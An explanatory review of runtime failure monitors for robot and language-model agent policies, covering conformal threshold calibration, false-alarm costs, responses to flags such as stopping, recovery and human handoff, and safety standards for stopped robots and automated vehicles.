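# The costs of acting on robot failure flags by stopping, recovering or calling a human

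## What does a failure flag tell a robot, and what can it do next?

A learned robot policy is a program, nearly always a neural network, that converts sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers train it on examples instead of writing it by hand, and most of the examples are recordings of people steering a robot through a task. The largest recent policies are vision-language-action models. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes how one runs. The model takes in several camera images, the robot's joint and gripper positions, and an instruction in ordinary language, and outputs a "chunk", a short sequence of future actions. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, and the model then computes a new one from fresh images. The loop repeats until the robot finishes the task, fails or runs out of time. One such attempt is called an episode.

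In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one of these policies on eight tabletop jobs, such as closing a drawer or putting a toy mushroom on a plate. On a real arm, it failed in 254 of 399 attempts. In more than half of those failures, the gripper never got a secure hold on the object.

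A runtime monitor is a second program that scores each episode as it runs for signs that the robot is failing or about to fail. When the score crosses a threshold, the monitor raises a failure flag. Monitors differ mainly in how they compute the score. Some measure how much the camera images, or the policy's internal activations, differ from those in successful runs. Others check whether the newest action chunk contradicts the previous one, or sample many chunks at once and measure how much they vary. Monitoring takes computing time. Podolinsky and colleagues measured 0.12 milliseconds per step for their own small network and 21 milliseconds for a method that samples ten chunks. Seligmann and colleagues warn that added delay can itself disturb the robot's motion.

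The flag is only a number crossing a line. Unless an engineer has connected it to some response, the arm keeps moving.

### Four outcomes

Episodes fall into four groups, depending on whether the monitor flagged them and whether they would have failed without intervention. Three rates describe a monitor in use, with symbols taken from *RESCUE* (2026), by Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues. Failure prevalence, p, is the share of all episodes that would fail without intervention. The detection rate, d, is the share of those failing episodes that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of episodes that would succeed without intervention but that the monitor flags anyway.

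| | Would have failed | Would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | detected failure: p × d | false alarm: (1 − p) × f |
| **No flag** | missed failure: p × (1 − d) | undisturbed success: (1 − p) × (1 − f) |

Researchers can usually fill in the table because they run the monitor over recorded episodes in which nobody acted on the flags. In a working fleet, the robot stops or changes course, and nobody learns how the episode would otherwise have ended. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues avoided this problem in simulation by saving the state of the robot and its surroundings at intervals and replaying each saved moment under different responses.

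The detection rate d also doesn't measure how early a failure is flagged. A dropped cup counts as detected even if the monitor flags the drop only after the cup hits the floor. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore separately count the failures that their monitor flags by the time the mistake becomes apparent or a human operator would have taken over.

None of the three rates is the one an operator would probably ask for first, which is the share of flags that are real. That share is

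p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f),

and it depends heavily on how often the robot fails in the first place. Take a monitor with d = 90% and f = 10%. On a robot that fails in 5% of episodes, 1,000 episodes contain 50 failures, of which the monitor flags 45, and 950 successes, of which it flags 95. Only 32% of the flags are real. On an arm that fails as often as the one in the mushroom experiment, 94% of the same monitor's flags would be real. Laboratory tests tend to use tasks on which the policy fails a lot, since otherwise there would be little to detect, so flags look more trustworthy there than they would on a robot that mostly works.

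### Setting the threshold

Someone has to choose the threshold, and the usual method in recent work is conformal calibration. It sets the threshold from past scores in a way that bounds a chosen error rate without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the general theory. The simplest version for robots needs only successful episodes:

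1. Collect n successful episodes that played no part in training the monitor, and score them.
2. From each episode, keep only the highest score it reached.
3. Sort these n values from smallest to largest.
4. Choose α, the false-alarm rate to tolerate, and compute k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The k-th value in the sorted list is the threshold. If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises a flag.

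With 50 episodes and α = 10%, (n+1)(1−α) is 45.9, so k is 46 and the threshold is the 46th lowest of the 50 values. If a new successful episode is of the same kind as the old ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places when ranked with the 50 old scores. The monitor flags it only if it lands in the top five, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%.

The monitor is guaranteed to flag a new successful episode with probability at most α, provided that the new episode and the calibration episodes are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would leave their joint distribution unchanged. New lighting, a worn gripper or a retrained policy can each break that condition, and realised rates do sometimes exceed the target. In *MOON* (2026), on navigation by written instruction, the realised rate was 13.0% against a target of 10%.

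The "+1" in the formula matters when n is small. Without it, the rule would pick the 45th of the 50 values, and the bound would loosen to 6/51, or 11.8%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses an uncorrected version and so treats its false-alarm level as approximate. The correction also sets a minimum amount of data. For α = 5%, a finite threshold requires at least 19 successes, which is exactly the number in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026). The threshold is then the highest of the 19 values, so a single odd episode can determine it.

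The guarantee covers only successful episodes. It does not bound missed failures, which would require failing episodes for calibration, or the share of flags that are false. Even a monitor that used random numbers as scores would satisfy it. With α = 10%, that monitor would flag about 10% of successes and, if failing episodes ran no longer than successful ones, about 10% of failures. On a robot that fails 5% of the time, about 95% of its flags would be false. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the guarantee of any conformal method holds however bad the score is, but that the score determines whether the result is useful.

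### Frames are not episodes

Monitors compute a score many times per episode, so a false alarm rate reported per frame can look small even when many episodes contain a false alarm. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the frames in successful episodes, and each episode lasts 600 frames, or 30 seconds at 20 frames per second. If frames were independent, the chance of at least one false flag in an episode would be 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%.

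In real episodes, a score that is high in one frame is usually high in the next, so false flags bunch together and fall in fewer episodes than they would if frames were independent. The per-frame rate alone does not determine how many episodes are affected. The per-episode rate could be as low as 0.1%, if a few episodes have flags in every frame, or as high as 60%, if no episode has more than one flag. Since a single flag is enough to stop the robot, the episode is the unit to count. Step 2 of the recipe therefore reduces each episode to one number before sorting.

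### One threshold is not the average threshold

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, but a real robot runs with one threshold from one set. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of the realised false-alarm rate, which for n = 50 and α = 10% has a mean of 9.8% and a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Under that distribution, even when nobody has made a mistake, about 43% of calibration sets of that size yield a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 10%, and about one set in forty yields a rate above 19%.

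More data narrows the spread slowly. The variance is roughly α(1−α)/(n+2), a formula from *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), so halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many episodes. With 1,000 calibration episodes, the realised rate typically falls between 8% and 12%. A thousand successful runs are hard to collect on a physical robot, and in the toy mushroom experiment each calibration set held only 12 to 14. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee that applies to the single predictor in hand and remains informative when data is scarce. It was developed for engineering simulations, which also face a shortage of data.

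### FIPER, a worked example

FIPER, a detector that Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) present in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, learns only from successful episodes and combines two scores. The first measures how unfamiliar the robot's camera observations are. A small network is trained on observations from successful episodes to reproduce the outputs of a frozen network with random weights, and the gap between their outputs grows when an observation is unfamiliar. The second score measures uncertainty about what to do next. FIPER samples between 30 and 256 possible action chunks, depending on the task, sorts the gripper positions they imply into bins, and computes the entropy. A choice between a few clear options gives low entropy, which rises as the samples scatter. FIPER sums each score over a sliding window of recent steps and raises a flag only when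 both sums exceed their thresholds. Requiring both removes many false alarms, because a robot can cope with some unfamiliar scenes and can hesitate briefly before succeeding.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table). They altered many of the test scenes to provoke failures. They calibrated FIPER on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, and averaged the results over target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%.

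| FIPER threshold | Conformal guarantee | Failures detected (d) | False alarms (f) | Average time of detection, as share of maximum episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set separately for each time step | no | about 92% | 35% | 30% |
| Constant | yes | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Band that follows the usual course of the score | yes | 72% | 16% | 47% |

The headline result, in the first row, uses a threshold that carries no guarantee. This threshold treats each time step separately, so with targets of 1–10% it still raised false alarms in 35% of successful episodes, ranging from 7% for the chair to 56% for a simulated block-pushing task. The two thresholds that carry a guarantee cut false alarms by more than half but still exceeded their targets, and they miss many more failures and flag the rest later. Römer and colleagues attribute the excess false alarms to the altered scenes, which the guarantee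 does not cover, and suggest that larger calibration sets might help, as might keeping them separate from the training episodes. With only ten successes for calibration (n = 10), the exact rule for a constant threshold gives a finite value only when α is at least 1/11, about 9.1%.

If a robot fails in one episode out of twenty, the rates in the first row would produce about seven false flags for every real one, and those in the second row about four. This projection is rough because a reliable robot would presumably also meet fewer strange scenes than these test robots did.

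### What the robot can do about a flag

The easiest response to set up is to carry on. If the flag was false, the robot loses nothing by continuing. If it was real, the robot uses up the rest of the attempt and may break something. Every failure in the simulations of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran to the time limit of 220 steps, so ignoring a real flag there meant using all 220.

A robot can stop in two ways. In a safe stop, it enters a state in which waiting adds little further risk and stays there until it is restarted, which uses up working time. In a stop-and-reset, it abandons the attempt, the scene is returned to its starting arrangement, and a new attempt begins. This requires a reset and a full second attempt, which may also fail, but it can still be better than carrying on. In one simulated case, a loosely held block fell where the arm could hardly reach it. When the robot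 carried on, it grabbed at the block repeatedly and timed out. Resetting let it finish the job sooner.

Recovery is an automatic response that tries to rescue the current episode without a person. The scripted version in *RESCUE* freezes the arm, lowers and opens the gripper if its last command meets a set condition, then backs away and lets the policy resume. This takes 20 to 30 of the episode's 220 steps. *Body and Soul* (2026) first has a vision-language model reword the instruction, for example by naming the colour of the tool to pick up. A temporary takeover normally becomes available only after two confirmed physical failures at the same stage, such as two missed grasps. Recovery uses time that the attempt may need later, and it can also cause a disruption, which means turning a success into a failure, for example by opening the gripper on an object the robot was holding securely.

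Switching to a stronger policy takes more computation. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) uses a 450-million-parameter model by default and switches to a 4.14-billion-parameter model when a monitor flags trouble. The large model was active on 38% of steps and saved about a tenth of the episodes that the small model would have failed. Running the large model all the time takes roughly 4.6 times as much computation.

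The last option is a handoff, which passes a decision or direct control to a person. This takes up the person's attention, and the robot loses time until they respond. Römer and colleagues point out that a misplaced object in a warehouse is often harmless, whereas somebody would have to check every false flag by hand. For this reason, the robots in *Recova* (2026) try automatic recovery first, and a human demonstrates the task only after two interventions in a row. This lets one operator look after several stations, but if two stations need a demonstration at once, one of them has to wait.

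## When does acting on a flag do more good than harm?

Apart from carrying on, every response to a flag changes what the robot does next, so it can spoil an episode as well as save one. The simplest way to weigh the two effects is to count successes. Suppose engineers run the same tasks twice, once leaving the robot alone and once acting on every flag. Let r be the share of failing episodes that become successes, and b the share of successful episodes that become failures. With failure prevalence p, the success rate changes by

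p × r − (1 − p) × b.

The change is positive only if p is larger than b / (r + b), the break-even prevalence.

Suppose a monitor and a recovery routine together rescue 27% of failures (r) and disrupt 1% of episodes that would have succeeded (b). If the robot fails in 15% of episodes, then in 1,000 episodes the routine rescues about 40 of the 150 failures and disrupts 8 or 9 of the 850 successes, which raises the success rate by 3.2 percentage points. If the robot fails in only 2% of episodes, the routine rescues about 5 of the 20 failures and disrupts about 10 of the 980 successes, which lowers the success rate by 0.4 points. Rescues and disruptions balance when the robot fails in 3.6% of episodes.

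These two cases differ only in the policy, so an engineer who installs a better policy but keeps the same monitor can end up with more failures than the new policy would have without a monitor.

Both r and b depend on the response as much as on the monitor. The rescue share r is the detection rate d multiplied by the chance that the response saves a flagged failure, and b is the false-alarm rate f multiplied by the chance that the response ruins an episode that was going well. Those two chances determine the best threshold for the monitor. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), a lower threshold raised detection from 80% to 96% and false alarms from 2.0% to 6.1%. Over the paper's 2,772 test episodes, that means about five more false alarms for each additional failure detected. Lowering the threshold therefore does more good than harm only if the response is at least five times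 as likely to save a failing episode as to ruin a successful one.

### Rescues and disruptions on robots

In *Body and Soul*, a vision-language model supervises a robot policy in simulated kitchens and steps in when progress stalls. Over 200 scenes, it rescued 37 of the policy's 85 failures (r = 43.5%) but turned 11 of its 115 successes into failures (b = 9.6%). Success rose from 57.5% to 70.5%. At those rates the break-even prevalence is 18%, so supervision helps only if the policy alone fails more often than that. If the policy already succeeded 95% of the time, supervision with the same r would have to preserve about 98% of those successes to raise the success rate. At the measured b, it would lower the rate by about 7 points.

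That projection is probably too pessimistic, judging by a control experiment in the same work. The control had no supervisor and repeated the original instruction every 160 steps. Overall success barely changed, from 57.5% to 56.5%, but the control "rescued" 17 of the 85 failures and "disrupted" 19 of the 115 successes, including all 11 that the supervised robot had lost. A policy that succeeds on a scene one time and fails the next will produce such swaps without any intervention. With the control's rates and p = 5%, the formula would predict a loss of nearly 15 points from just repeating the instruction. Paired runs give a fair estimate of the net change on the robot tested, but they tend to overstate both r and b, and the error grows when the two rates are applied to a much better policy.

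It is safer to test a flag response both where the policy often fails and where it rarely does. In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that predicts what the cameras should show if the planned actions work, and raises a flag when the real images diverge. The system then rewrites the rest of the action chunk. On simulated household tasks, acting on flags raised success from 61.4% to 68.9%. They then tested it, with the same threshold, on episodes with harmless disturbances such as a slightly shaking camera, where acting on flags lowered success from 97.4% to 96.5%. The monitor raised a false alarm in 6.5% of these episodes and the response disrupted 1.2%. Most false alarms therefore did no damage, but with so few failures left to rescue, the disruptions were enough to lower success overall.

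Even a brief pause to check a flag is risky in a healthy episode if the robot's policy keeps a memory of camera frames sampled at regular intervals. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) tested such a policy by making the robot briefly pause or fidget during counting tasks. Nothing relevant to the task changed, but the policy treated the idle time as completed work and stopped early. Successes fell from 47 to 16 out of 50 on one task and from 44 to 10 on another. Keeping the idle frames out of the memory restored performance.

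### An accurate critic that made things worse

The rescue-and-disruption formula comes from work on language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, for example by searching for documents and then answering a question. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic to read an agent's steps and predict whether the task would fail. When the predicted chance of failure passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or left the action in place and added a warning.

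The critic was accurate, with an AUROC of 0.94 on unseen tasks. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen failing case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold or on how common failures are, and it doesn't measure what happens after a flag.

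On a set of questions that require combining several facts, an agent built on the model MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time alone and 38% of the time with the critic undoing its actions, a drop of 26 percentage points. An agent built on GLM-4.7 lost 0 to 4 points on the same questions. On a smaller set of 30 general assistant tasks, the MiniMax-M2.1 agent lost at least 30 points.

Poor timing of the flags explains only part of the harm. An agent built on Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time alone. Its success rate fell to 51% when the critic intervened, and to 49% when interventions came at random moments at the same overall rate. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that a perfect critic, intervening only in tasks that were going to fail, would raise success by 4 to 8 percentage points. The gain was small because the agents seldom recovered even when the intervention was justified. Nearly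 all of the harm came from interventions in the first two steps of tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed.

The result reversed on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores where the agents mostly fail. The Qwen agent's success rate there rose from 5.8% to 8.6%.

Vasudev and colleagues propose running about 50 tasks with and without intervention to estimate p, r and b, then switching the system on only if p exceeds b / (r + b) by a safe margin. Their pilot on ALFWorld gave p ≈ 89%, r ≈ 12% and b ≈ 56%, which puts the break-even value of p at 82%. Intervention was therefore expected to help, and it did in the full run of 202 tasks.

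Fifty tasks is a small sample for estimating b, because an agent that succeeds 11% of the time completes only five or six of them per run. If a good robot fails in 5% of episodes, a 50-episode pilot contains two or three failures, which is too few to estimate r. Seeing 30 failures would take about 600 episodes, each run under both conditions.

The formula applies unchanged to robots because it only tallies outcomes, but the rates don't carry over. A disruption rate of 56% is far above anything in the robot experiments described here, apart from the counting tasks, and the mechanism is different too. Software can undo an agent's last action exactly, but a robot can't undo a spill. Vasudev and colleagues found that running a task twice and keeping the better result had more potential than intervening midway, but before a robot can repeat a physical task, someone or something has to reset the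 scene.

### High risk does not mean that help will work

Two episodes can be equally likely to fail and still call for different responses, if a little help would save one and the other is beyond saving. A score that estimates only the chance of failure can't distinguish them, however accurate it is. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Calibration Is Not Control* and test it, also on ALFWorld. The decision depends on the intervention's advantage, which is the expected value of intervening minus the expected value of carrying on.

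One study replayed an agent to a chosen point in a task and compared three options from there: carrying on, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. Among points with a failure score above 0.7, handing off was best at 46% and quitting was best at 48%, and the two kinds of point were mixed together all along the scale. A standard correction cut the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but the average loss compared with the best available option stayed at 0.318. The correction changes the scores but keeps the cases in the same order, so a threshold can only split them in ways that were already possible.

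Zhang and colleagues kept the predictor's inputs and structure fixed but trained it on how valuable the handoff turned out to be instead of on whether the agent failed. The average loss fell from 0.513 to 0.094. On 300 new tasks, they then tested a controller trained on the outcomes of interventions, with a stronger language model taking the handoffs. It handed over 35% of tasks and 45% succeeded, while a controller triggered by failure scores handed over 48% and 37% succeeded. The benefit was small on two sets of reasoning problems, where the only help available was the same model checking its own answer. The 300-task test also doesn't separate the effect of better handoffs from that of quitting hopeless tasks sooner.

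Training a predictor this way requires the outcomes of several responses from the same starting point. A simulator can provide them because it can return to that point exactly for each response, which a physical robot can't do.

### Replaying the same moment

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared running a recovery with letting the policy carry on, using simulated robot arms. They ran two vision-language-action policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, through 1,562 tabletop episodes, 262 of which failed. They saved the simulation at every boundary between action chunks, 8 or 10 steps apart. They then restarted from 10,083 of these saved moments several times each, either letting the policy continue or running their scripted recovery first, which produced 128,340 branches.

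The branches from one moment differ because the researchers added a little random noise to the arm's movements. They ran 4 branches per response at each moment, then increased this to 16 for borderline moments. A moment counts as recoverable if some available response has at least a 50% chance of completing the task in the time remaining. The researchers estimated that chance cautiously to allow for luck, so with 16 branches, a response needed at least 10 successes. The recoverability horizon of an episode is its last recoverable moment.

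In the main set of tests, OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 episodes of altered tasks. Only 14 of those failures contained a saved moment from which carrying on had an even chance of success. Adding the scripted recovery raised the number to 34. In the other 32, neither response had an even chance from any saved moment, so even a perfect monitor could not have dependably rescued them with these tools.

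The 14 were episodes in which the policy had originally carried on and failed, but slightly different arm movements would often have led to success. With the noise switched off, carrying on repeated the original run, so it rescued none of the 61 failures that could be replayed exactly. The scripted recovery still produced recoverable moments in 31 of those 61, so its benefit did not come from the noise.

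The horizon often comes early, so the best moment to act may have passed by the time something has visibly gone wrong. When carrying on was the only option, the median horizon was step 44 of 220. That was about 7 steps after the robot first tried to grasp the object and, in episodes where it later dropped the object, 34 steps before the drop. With both responses available, the median horizon was step 64.

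Running the recovery script first did not always help. For π0.5, 25 of 55 failures were recoverable by carrying on, and 25 with the script. The researchers also made two weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT by adding more noise to its movements. In the noisier version, 51 of 87 failures were recoverable by carrying on but only 41 with the script. The script presumably does harm when the policy would have recovered by itself. The time limit also matters. When the researchers gave π0.5 a fresh time allowance after each restored moment, instead of what remained of the original 220 steps, 29 of the 55 failures changed classification. A horizon therefore depends on the policy, the response and the time limit.

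### The break-even false-alarm rate

Success rates don't account for time. If a robot can always reset the scene and try again, it eventually completes every task, so the relevant measure is the cost per completed task. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measure this for the stop-and-reset response, in units of one reset. They set the cost of robot time so that a median successful episode, which takes 97 steps for OpenVLA-OFT, equals a tenth of a reset.

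Stopping a real failure early saves only the rest of that attempt, because the robot would have needed a reset anyway. A false alarm is much more expensive. The robot pays for a reset it didn't need and then has to complete the task from the beginning, which may involve further failures. Against that, it saves only the few steps the interrupted attempt still had to run. Acting on flags breaks even when the total savings equal the total losses:

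p × d × c × (T − t) = (1 − p) × f × (1 + C − c × s).

Here c is the cost of one step, and T is the length of a failing episode. The average step at which the monitor flags a failure is t, and s is the average number of steps a wrongly stopped episode still needed to finish. C is the expected cost of completing a task from a fresh start when nobody acts on flags. Solving for f gives the break-even false-alarm rate, f*.

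One example is a simple monitor that tracks how long the gripper has gone without moving at least a centimetre between checks. For OpenVLA-OFT on the altered tasks, p = 13.72%, d = 87.9%, T = 220, t = 133 and C = 0.297. On average, the wrongly stopped episodes ended at step 61.9 and would otherwise have lasted 116.0 steps, so s = 54.1.

1. One step costs 0.1 / 97 = 0.00103 resets.
2. A detected failure saves 220 − 133 = 87 steps, or 0.0897 resets.
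3. A false alarm costs 1 + 0.297 − 0.056 = 1.241 resets.
4. There are 0.1372 / 0.8628 = 0.159 failures for every success.
5. The break-even rate is f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.0897 / 1.241 = 1.01%.

The researchers tuned the monitor to a false-alarm rate of 5%, but on new episodes the rate was 7.25%, about seven times the break-even rate. In 1,000 attempts, the monitor correctly flags about 121 failures, and stopping those attempts saves the equivalent of 11 resets. It also raises about 63 false alarms, which add the equivalent of 78 resets. Each completed task therefore takes the equivalent of 0.0835 more resets than if the robot had ignored the monitor, an increase of 28%. For π0.5, the break-even rate is even lower, at 0.45%, and the actual false-alarm rate was 7.04%.

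A better monitor could tolerate more false alarms, but not many more. Suppose it flagged every failure at the first step, so that d = 1 and t = 0. Each flagged failure would then save all 220 steps, but that equals only 0.227 resets, and successes outnumber failures by six to one. The break-even false-alarm rate would be between 2.8% and 3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT, depending on when the false alarms occur and how long those episodes would have lasted, and between 2.0% and 2.4% for π0.5. Under these assumptions, connecting a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate to a reset does more harm than good, however well the monitor detects failures.

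### Comparison with a timer

Most successful episodes finish well before the time limit, so a robot can also save time by giving up earlier. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested a rule that uses no sensor data and stops any attempt still running at step 168. It required 0.0038 more resets per completed task than never stopping, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The progress monitor did far worse, requiring 0.0835 more.

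The timer also shows that standard scores can easily mislead. Every failure runs to the time limit and every success ends sooner, so counting the steps in a finished episode separates the two perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. This difference in length also raises the AUROC of a monitor whose score tends to climb as an episode goes on. The progress monitor had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole episodes but only 0.637 when the researchers restricted it to an early part of each one.

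The other monitors did no better on cost. One that reads the policy's internal activations ranked failures well, but its false-alarm rate rose from a target of 5% to 26.5% on new tasks, and it added about half a reset to the cost of each completed task. Another, which measures how much π0.5's sampled actions disagree, had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, close to the ideal detector's limit, but it was far from ideal at detecting failures and did slightly worse than no monitor. Responding to flags with the scripted recovery instead of a reset reduced the added cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor clearly beat ignoring the flags on either policy. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost directly, the thresholds for five of eight combinations of monitor and response never raised a flag in testing.

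Acting on flags helped in some tests where the robot failed often. On the deliberately weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, the monitor that reads internal activations reduced resets per completed task in three of six evaluations. The largest reduction was 0.043, on a version that failed in 34% of episodes. That version had about one failure for every two successes, over three times the ratio in the main tests, so there were more real failures to catch for each false alarm. The evidence for a benefit is still thin. In a stricter analysis, which treated variants of the same task as related instead of independent, none of the 15 combinations of monitor and test set reliably led to fewer resets than ignoring the flags. Acting on flags can also do harm when failures are frequent. On a version that failed in 58% of episodes, the progress monitor's false-alarm rate was within the range allowed for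 an ideal detector, but using it still added 0.26 resets per task because it flagged failures late and missed some.

### What would change the answer

These results come entirely from simulation, with two policies, ten underlying tasks and one scripted recovery. The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs would be different in a warehouse or a kitchen, and some of them greatly affect the result.

One input is the penalty for a reset, which Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose themselves. They also tried penalties from 2 to 20 median successful episodes per reset, and stopping on the progress monitor's flags did more harm than good at all of them. But when a robot picks parts from a bin, a failed pick may need no reset beyond moving the arm back. With the other inputs unchanged, the formula gives a break-even penalty of about 76 steps of robot time, or roughly three quarters of a successful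 episode. Below that, stopping on this monitor's flags is worthwhile even with 7.25% false alarms.

The break-even rate also depends on the time limit. If the limit were 440 steps instead of 220 and failures still ran to the end, the rate would rise from 1.0% to about 3.5%. If a stuck robot waits until somebody notices it, it could waste far more time than that.

The largest omission is damage. All 262 failures were timeouts, so the only thing a failing robot could lose was time. Real robots drop things, jam mechanisms and knock over whatever is nearby. Suppose that each failure left to run its course causes damage worth D resets on average, and that stopping on a flag prevents it. A detected failure then saves c × (T − t) + D. The cost of a false alarm rises as well, because the replacement attempt might itself end in a damaging failure, which adds D × p / (1 − p) to C. For the progress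 monitor on OpenVLA-OFT, the break-even rate becomes:

| Average damage per failure, in resets | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.25 | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.2% |
| 1 | 10.9% |
| 5 | 34.9% |

The monitor's actual rate of 7.25% becomes acceptable once D passes about 0.6, which can happen even if most failures break nothing. If one failure in a hundred breaks something that costs as much as 60 resets, D averages 0.6.

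The calculation assumes that the monitor flags a failure before the damage happens. This monitor raises its flags at step 133 on average, when a falling cup may well have already hit the floor. If only half of the flagged failures are stopped in time, D has to reach about 1.3 resets before acting on the flags does more good than harm. If all the flags come too late, acting on them prevents no damage.

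## What does stopping cost, and is a stopped robot safe?

An engineer who connects a failure flag to a stop also has to choose which kind of stop to use. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists them for the company's arms.

| Stop category | What the controller does | Motor power afterwards |
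|---|---|---|
| 0 | cuts power at once | off |
| 1 | brings the robot to a controlled halt, then cuts power | off |
| 2 | brings the robot to a controlled halt | on |

A category 0 stop is the most drastic and gives the least control. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to *Glossaries*, part of a robot manual. In a category 1 stop, the arm keeps to its path. On one ABB robot controller, power is cut about one second after the stop begins, according to the manual *Protective stop and emergency stop*. Category 2 is the quickest to restart from, but wenglor's *Stop Category* rules it out for shutdowns when there is danger, presumably because the motors still have power and a fault could set them moving again. Universal Robots classifies its category 2 stops under an additional standard, which includes a type (SS2) where a safety function checks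 that the joints stay still.

ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, sorts stops by purpose. Part 1 of the 2025 edition covers emergency, protective and normal stops, according to iTeh Standards' summary, *Robotics — Safety requirements*. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by hitting a red button. A protective stop happens automatically to protect people. On the ABB controller, for example, a sensor can trigger one when somebody enters the robot's work area. A normal stop is for everything else and should happen safely, for instance without accidentally releasing the load. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, adds that the normal stop should discourage people from misusing the emergency stop.

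A failure flag from a learned monitor should probably trigger a normal stop. Even the better of FIPER's guaranteed thresholds missed more than a quarter of failures, which would be unacceptable in a sensor that protects people's hands. A robot with a failure monitor therefore still needs its protective stop.

### When standing still is dangerous

Suppose an arm is carrying a heavy part over a workbench. In a category 0 stop, the arm may swing off its path, and a gripper that needs power to hold the part will drop it if its power is cut too. A machine may also keep moving after the power goes off, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the working area while it coasts down. In a category 2 stop, the robot keeps hold of the part, but the part hangs in the air until somebody restarts or unloads the robot. The task matters too, since liquid keeps flowing if a robot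 freezes while pouring it.

A legged robot that balances actively falls over when it loses power, and it may land on the person who pressed the stop button. It can stay standing if the power stays on and its balancing software still works. Existing standards don't cover this hazard. According to a proposal on the website of MTA, a British manufacturing association, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that have to balance. ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that keep themselves upright on legs, wheels or anything else. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft under expert review, so manufacturers had no finished standard to build to.

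A car has no trouble standing still, but other traffic may run into it.

### The minimal risk condition

An automated car sometimes can't go on driving because something has broken, it has left the conditions it was designed for, or it is stuck. Regulations then require a minimal risk manoeuvre, which should bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stationary state meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examine what European rules and international standards require once the car has stopped. Under EU rules, a fully automated car may leave the minimal risk condition only once its own checks or an operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. The standard ISO 23793-1 always requires a human to be involved in restarting. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules on how to get the car moving again, and no rules at all on removing a car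 that can't continue.

A "minimal risk manoeuvre" takes the car to the lowest risk it can reach from where it is, which may still be high. Stopping in a motorway lane can be the best option available and still be unacceptable. A remote operator might then try to move the car to the hard shoulder, but the connection could drop halfway, or the damaged car could swerve into the next lane. Kröger and Brettin conclude that operators will sometimes have to choose between two unacceptable risks. They suggest keeping automated cars off roads where a minimal risk manoeuvre would end in an unacceptable position, even if the cars can drive well there.

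They also cite earlier work that judges a minimal risk condition by how often cars end up in it, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves it. By that measure, false alarms on the road are a safety problem as well as a nuisance, because each one exposes the car and everyone behind it to the risk of an unnecessary stop.

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The UN texts use the term "mitigated risk condition". The draft requirements, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, specify when a vehicle must reach this condition but not how or where. The examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from April, notes that companies need not report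 a vehicle that reaches the condition in an unsafe place. A car stopped in a live lane may therefore count as a successful fallback.

### Stops in the wrong place

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of driverless vehicles that caused trouble by stopping. In Austin, Texas, in 2026, a car reportedly stopped near the scene of a shooting that killed three people and put 14 in hospital. It blocked an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered it out of the way. In 2025, a food delivery robot hesitated while crossing a road and held up a fire engine. Neither vehicle hit anything, so neither incident would appear in a safety record based on collisions.

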